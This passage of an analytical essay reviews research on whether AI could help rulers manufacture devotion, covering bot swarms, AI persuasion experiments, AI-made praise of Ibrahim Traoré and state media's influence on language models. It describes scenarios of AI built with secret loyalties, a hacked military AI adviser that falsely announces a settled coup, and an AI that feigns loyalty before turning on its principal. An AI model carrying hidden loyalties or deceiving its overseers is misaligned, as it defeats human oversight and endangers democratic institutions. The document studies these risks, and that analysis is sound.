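A ruler can learn nothing about his officials from invented supporters, except perhaps who ordered them. Invented supporters are also a weak display of power of the kind Wedeen described. The president's portrait in shop windows along a street shows that he can make shopkeepers obey, whereas a million fake accounts, if people know they are fake, show only that he has the computers to run them.

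AI-run accounts could create real support for a ruler if people don't know the accounts are fake. Researchers on influence operations worry about "swarms", groups of AI-run personas that coordinate, join online communities and gain followers. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, a researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, calls the danger "synthetic consensus", the illusion that everyone agrees. As he explains in UBC's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), a swarm tries many versions of a message, measures how people respond and spreads the ones that work. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* adds that an illusion of wide agreement can shift people's opinions and norms. As people followed the apparent majority and began to praise the leader themselves, some of the praise would come from real people, and exposing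 the fake accounts might no longer undo the effect.

Fake crowds mislead people who underestimate how easy they are to make, and should become less effective as people find out. Take the ruler from Gehlbach and colleagues' model, who has a 30 percent chance of being popular. Suppose an observer thinks an unpopular ruler could fill the internet with supporters only one time in ten. After seeing the supporters, the observer will put the chance that he is popular at 81 percent. If AI actually lets any ruler do this every time, the observer's estimate should stay at 30 percent.

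Fake crowds may also be better at hiding a leader's decline than at making people love him, because in Russia, reports that Putin's support was weak lowered his support, but reports that it was strong did not raise it. They still need human help for now. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) describes swarms as an emerging threat and predicts that the most likely near-term operations will combine AI's scale with people's cultural knowledge, credibility and judgement.

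The ruler could fool himself by reading posts that his own officials ordered from an AI, and he would know no more about the country than Stalin learned from films. Amodei expects AI surveillance to inform the ruler instead. A system that could read billions of conversations might list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never say so. If it worked, the ruler could learn who was loyal without asking for praise.

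### Ruling without willing people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could let a ruler do without loyal people. Even a dictator now needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. These people can refuse, so he has to earn and keep their allegiance. If AI systems and robots could do the same jobs, he could have them built to obey him.

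This requires AI that beats top human experts at things like weapons development and strategic planning, robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers, and somebody to put these systems into the army and the government with the wrong loyalties. Forethought suggests several ways this might happen. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and the threat of war could rush them into service before anyone has decided how they should respond to illegal orders. An AI company's chief executive could have secret loyalties built into systems that the army later buys. Only part of the army has to be automated, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the rest of the forces stayed out.

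After that, the public loses most of its means of resistance. A strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' work, and if machines have replaced soldiers too, no soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. The ruler could even replace the people who had helped him take power. When Qureshi asked why voters wouldn't stop this, Hadshar said that a government might eventually cancel an election and face no consequences: "Maybe people would be upset, but why would that matter?"

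Most of the uses political scientists describe for a cult would disappear in such a state. With few posts to fill, the ruler wouldn't need to find out who would lie to get one. The ruler would also have less reason to make people act "as if" they revered the leader, because their obedience would matter less. But a ruler who doesn't need devotion might still want it, as Stalin's edits to his own biography suggest, and AI would make that vanity easier to indulge.

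The ruler would also have to trust the AI. Kastner points out that an AI loyal to a chief executive looks basically identical from the outside to one that is using him and will later turn on him. The dictator's dilemma could therefore return in a new form, with a ruler who can't tell whether his AI's obedience will last.

Research on how dictatorships might last forever also emphasizes machines. Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (80,000 Hours, 2024) names three things that have ended totalitarian regimes: foreign rivals, resistance at home and trouble over the succession. Advanced AI could give a regime military superiority over its rivals, and could help it suppress resistance through surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons. A dictator could avoid a succession problem by leaving an AI in charge with instructions to pursue his goals after his death. Clare mentions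 social manipulation as a way to control what people know, but none of these three solutions requires people to love the leader. His rough estimate of the chance of stable totalitarianism is below 1 percent.

This may overlook how a cult can help justify a succession. The Kims have used one to hand power down, and an AI governing in a dead man's name might use something similar if it still needed people's cooperation. Kastner's scenario is unusual in mentioning a leader cult, but its chief executive could probably seize power with the army's autonomous weapons even without one.

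### Where the views conflict and what would settle it

Amodei believes AI could make people loyal and could also make their loyalty unnecessary. He writes that autocrats are now limited by their need for humans to carry out orders, because there is often a limit to how inhumane humans will be. AI-enabled autocracies would not have this problem, so it is unclear why they would brainwash anyone.

The two beliefs are compatible if a ruler needs different things at different times. Amodei suggests that surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country, with no clear moment when others would realise they had to respond. Loyalty would help a ruler most while he still depended on people, and machines could protect him later. Forethought also combines the two. In one of its scenarios, a head of state wins landslides with AI-designed messages before he dissolves the legislature.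 In another, officers planning a coup hack the AI adviser that most of the military uses, so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already settled. This works if the other officers believe resistance is hopeless, even if they dislike the plotters.

The three views conflict about what a ruler should spend his money on. If AI can make people sincerely devoted, he needs fewer police and has little use for fake crowds. If it can only produce more praise, he still needs the police, and he and everyone else may stop believing the praise. If machines can do all the work, he may want either kind of propaganda but doesn't need it.

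How much AI could help a ruler who wants devotion depends largely on how deep and lasting its influence can be. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that an AI might convince someone that a longtime adviser was secretly undermining them, but probably couldn't make anyone believe that 1 + 1 = 3. On that view, an AI might have persuaded Syrians that Hafiz al-Asad kept the country stable, but not that he was its premier pharmacist. That could be enough, since people can be devoted to a leader without believing every absurd claim about him.

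*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a disagreement about the same question. The author's friend argued that people, unlike software, notice when something strange is happening and push back. The author replied that if powerful historical figures could come to lead nations, so could a superintelligent AI working through human proxies. The historical examples show that one person can come to lead a nation, but not how many of the followers were sincere, which scholars of Stalin and Mao disagree about. Amodei's version also leaves open what would happen to people's loyalty if they lost contact with the AI that had produced it.

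The effect of AI also depends on whether displays of support create real support. If they do, a ruler could start with fake crowds and end up with real ones. If people learn to discount whatever they see online, AI would only give him more staged support, and he might be as surprised as Ceaușescu was in 1989, when a crowd assembled to cheer him in Bucharest booed him instead.

The remaining disagreement is about how long rulers will need willing people. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR that AI could be self-sustaining by 2036. She means that AI systems would run the factories, mines, chip plants and robots they depend on, and could keep expanding without human labour. A ruler could do without many of his soldiers well before that. But Hadshar accepts that manual work might become more valuable before machines take it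 over, because robots may lag behind software. During those years a ruler could have more reason to win over workers than he has now.

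## What the evidence shows about AI persuasion and AI-made praise of rulers

A ruler who wanted to use AI to make people devoted to him would need it to change their attitudes by a large amount and for a long time. Researchers have measured how much AI changes people's views and how long the changes last, but nearly always with opinions about policy.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and rated it again. Those who talked to the AI moved about 13 points further towards the position it argued for than people who had chatted about something non-political.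 The effect was 4.7 points for ordinary members of the public and 6.9 for professional canvassers. It was 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions, although they had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters with eight hours of coaching. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under those limits and 37 without them. The total number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. This would help a ruler with a poor record persuade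 people, but it's less clear that hearing many claims about a ruler would make anyone revere him.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. AI can therefore change what people do as well as what they say, at least when little is at stake.

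Most of these effects wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the policy experiments five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers offered the donors another £1 after about four and a half months, they found no effect from either the AI or the human persuaders. However, a ruler could have an AI talk to the same people again the next day.

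### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) comes closest to testing repeated influence of this kind. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

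Amodei's argument about brainwashing supposes an AI that influences someone for years, and eight weeks is much shorter. A rough calculation shows how much depends on whether the effects fade. Suppose each eight weeks adds 1 point. If nothing faded, the total would be about 33 points after five years. Now suppose the effects fade as they did for Hackenburg and colleagues, who found about a seventh of the AI's effect left after roughly ten months. At a constant rate, people would lose about 30 percent of the accumulated effect every eight weeks. The total, *x*, stops growing when the loss equals the gain:

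0.3*x* = 1, so *x* ≈ 3.3 points.

On these numbers, an AI doesn't become very influential just by being around for a long time. This assumes that effects fade at a constant rate, but the last part of an effect may fade very slowly or not at all. A more capable AI might also add more than 1 point at a time.

The difference between 1 and 21 points is probably more important. The open conversation worked much better, but someone had to sit through it. A covert persuader has to wait for its subject to come up, because people would soon notice if it praised the president when they asked for a recipe. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into the kind of conversation that persuades.

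Evidence from real campaigns points the same way. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections had chatbots text voters, and only 1.7 percent replied. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans did about 90 percent of the spending on AI-generated ads, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. The ad spending is weaker evidence than the reply rate, because many things decide an election and ads don't show how well AI persuades people in conversation.

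### Why a changed opinion is not devotion

Devotion is an attachment to a person that lasts through bad news, so even a 21-point shift in views on an economic policy would not amount to devotion. People can change their minds about a tax without caring much about it.

Experiments on voters' views of candidates come closer to measuring support for a leader. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a chatbot conversation of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. The effect was particularly strong among opponents, such as Trump supporters who came to see Kamala Harris more favourably. Milder opposition would help a ruler, but a Trump supporter who dislikes Harris slightly less is still far from devoted to her.

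*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* suggests that this may be a general pattern. The experimenters told an AI to strengthen or weaken participants' existing views on issues such as housing and immigration. The AI reliably made people less confident in their views, for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident. Perhaps people who already felt sure had little room to become surer. If the result holds for leaders too, AI would be more useful for undermining a rival than for turning a mild supporter into a devoted one.

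In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the effects on attitudes did not predict the effects on behaviour. An AI might therefore improve a president's ratings without bringing more people to his rallies, or the reverse.

### Attachment to the chatbot itself

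Some people become attached to chatbots. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the AI, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship, by directly adjusting the model's internal activity.

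In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session they had got used to the warmth, and the difference was only 4 points. Yet they came to want the AI's company more. Their sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher with the warm versions and grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the AI. Meanwhile they felt less understood by it, and their psychological and social health did not noticeably improve.

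A ruler might try to exploit this by having a popular AI companion praise him. Kirk and colleagues did not test whether attachment to a chatbot can transfer to a person it praises, but several of their results suggest this would be difficult. People relied on the AI more when they talked about their feelings than when they talked about politics. The warmest version did worse than a moderately warm one, so a companion that also gushed about a ruler might put users off. Access to the user's earlier conversations did not make the AI more likeable, engaging or helpful. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI gains influence by getting to know someone, although a month of short chats may not have revealed much about each user.

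Participants were, however, willing to share personal information, rating their comfort with doing so at 68 out of 100 on average across all versions. A ruler might get more out of such an AI by using it to gather that information.

### AI-made praise of Ibrahim Traoré

The clearest case of large-scale AI-made praise is that of Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a coup in September 2022, aged 34. New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen* describes a genre of images, audio and video about him made or altered with AI. In one video, a fake R. Kelly sits at a piano and sings a tearful prayer called "God Protect Ibrahim Traoré". In another, a fake Beyoncé kneels in prayer. Some channels reuse the same lyrics for several singers. Other videos show Traoré launching satellites or giving speeches he never gave. More than 26 million people have watched and shared one of these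 speeches, in which the fake Traoré asks why a continent so rich in minerals is poor.

The magazine searched YouTube over several weeks and analysed 560 videos on five channels. The ten most popular videos on each channel had over 5.2 million views altogether. On TikTok it found 15 accounts featuring Traoré and 15 for each of the two generals fighting Sudan's civil war, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan and Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. The 100 most-viewed videos had 144 million views, including 95 million for the top 25. The TikTok totals combine all three men, so they don't show how popular the videos of Traoré were. They can also include repeat views by the same person.

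Some people make these videos for money. Several accounts sell courses on how to profit from viral AI videos, though it is unclear how much the videos themselves earn. Other makers are enthusiasts, such as Paul Mucheke Wangechi, a 27-year-old digital marketer in Kenya who runs a YouTube channel called The Sahel Informer. He says AI makes content much cheaper to produce, but people shouldn't use it to make things up. Bilal Tairou, an African fact-checker, thinks some of the videos belong to organised propaganda campaigns and that ordinary people share many others because they find them moving.

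Mao badges also came largely from people outside the leadership, but those people lived under Mao and had reason to prove their loyalty. A marketer in Kenya has nothing to fear from Traoré and can't expect a post from him, so such videos don't test the loyalty of Traoré's officials or show that he can make anyone obey.

Many viewers know that the videos are fake and don't mind. "If this is AI, then let AI lead us," one wrote under the speech about minerals. John Mutuma, a law student in Nairobi, shares such clips and told New Lines Magazine that they "speak to a truth I feel inside" even if they aren't real. Unlike Wedeen's Syrians, who had to repeat claims they didn't believe, Mutuma shares the videos because he likes what they stand for. His attachment seems sincere, and debunking the videos would probably do little to weaken it.

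New Lines Magazine counted views and interviewed viewers but did not measure any change in support for Traoré, so its reporting doesn't show whether the videos created that attachment. People who already admire him are more likely to click on a song about him, and the platforms are then more likely to show them another. There are hints of a wider influence, but they are anecdotes from Kenya, which he doesn't rule. Samira Sawlani, a journalist, heard friends there who take little interest in politics repeat what they had seen about Traoré, and her landlady wished "we had someone like that". Tairou believes that Traoré's popularity is shallower than it looks and that social media has amplified a small message. Settling whether the videos increase support would require an experiment in which some people see them and others don't, preferably in Burkina Faso. Journalism is under attack there,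 and people might be careful about what they tell a researcher.

AI video may be no more persuasive than a long text, even though it can show a leader doing heroic things he never did. In *Let's Get Reel* (2026), an AI-generated video about foreign policy moved people's feelings and policy views no more than a long plain text did, and slightly less than a long text with AI images. All three had more effect than a short text. The experiment didn't test love of a leader, and its participants had agreed to take part. Outside an experiment, video's main advantage may be that people choose to watch it, since millions who would never read a long article about Traoré will watch an AI-generated Beyoncé sing about him.

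Politicians use AI propaganda very differently from country to country. For *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026) conducted 93 interviews about Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey. They found that local political, economic and social conditions shaped the adoption of AI more than the technology's abilities did. Political elites mostly added AI to methods they already had, such as bots and crudely edited clips. The interviews can't measure how well the propaganda works on the public.

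Larger powers have also circulated AI images of their leaders, sometimes as jokes. In May 2025 Donald Trump posted an AI picture of himself dressed as the pope, and the White House shared it. He later said somebody had made it in fun. In December 2023 Russian state television showed a student using an AI double of Putin to ask the president whether he had many body doubles. Putin replied that the only person who should look like him and speak with his voice was himself. Neither episode is evidence that such images increase support.

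### When the ruler controls every channel

Traoré's videos compete with everything else on YouTube and TikTok. A ruler who controls the media can have more influence over the information people get, and that control already affects chatbots he doesn't own. Language models learn from huge collections of web text. Governments put their news online for free, while many commercial publishers have made theirs harder to get.

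Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this process for China. They compared the Chinese part of a public collection of training text with news that the state had scripted or selected. About 1.6 percent of the documents overlapped heavily with this news, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Most of the matching documents came from sites that weren't known government or news sites, so a company couldn't remove the material just by blocking the party's newspapers.

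To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained an open model, Llama 2, on additional scripted articles. After training on 6,400 of them, it answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably than the original almost 80 percent of the time. The original agreed that China is an autocracy, while a version trained on scripted news disagreed, citing the "people's democracy". Commercial chatbots also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose languages are largely their own, chatbots described the government more favourably in the national language where the media were less free. This comparison shows only a correlation, since people who write in a country's language may like its government for other reasons. The training experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers chose the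 text they added.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when chatbots that search the web answered in a country's own language, they cited its state-controlled media 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. State outlets got about as many citations as their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets got far fewer. The bias therefore seems to come more from under-citing independent news than from over-citing state media.

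Rulers can also control chatbots directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that China requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) cites reports of state intervention or attempts to build politically aligned models in countries including Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. A model that won't call China an autocracy is still far from praising a ruler as extravagantly as the Syrian press praised Asad. The studies measure what the models write but don't show whether reading it makes anyone fonder of the ruler.

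Experiments in open societies could understate what AI would do under such a ruler, because he could remove the safeguards that limit it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase. A censor could block such corrections. One recent model almost entirely refused to promote the theories, but a ruler could have his own model built to comply. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them makes it less persuasive, and a ruler could omit that warning.

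A ruler could also make people listen. The small effect of covert persuasion is reassuring in a democracy because voters can avoid open persuasion, but governments have often made political instruction compulsory. North Koreans attend weekly self-criticism sessions, and an AI could run something similar for each person separately. Under those conditions, the 21-point effect of open persuasion might be a better guide than the 1-point effect of covert persuasion. However, more political instruction did not seem to make the Chinese students in Huang's study any more satisfied with the system. An AI can answer objections, unlike a lecture, so that finding doesn't settle whether compulsory sessions with an AI would work.

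The experiments may also overstate the effect. Participants had little reason to distrust the chatbot, whereas people who know the government runs their assistant may discount what it says about the government. People under heavy propaganda have also heard most of the arguments already, which may be why telling Russians that Putin was popular did not raise his support. And an AI can't do much about what people see for themselves, such as empty shops or a son who doesn't come back from the front.

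Fear could weaken AI persuasion where it is strongest, in answering a person's particular doubts. In an experiment, a participant who doubts a proposal can explain why, and the AI can respond to those reasons. Someone who suspects that the assistant reports to the police will keep the doubt private, agree that the president is a great man and end the conversation as soon as it seems safe. The assistant would then record a success, although the person was only acting "as if" they believed it.
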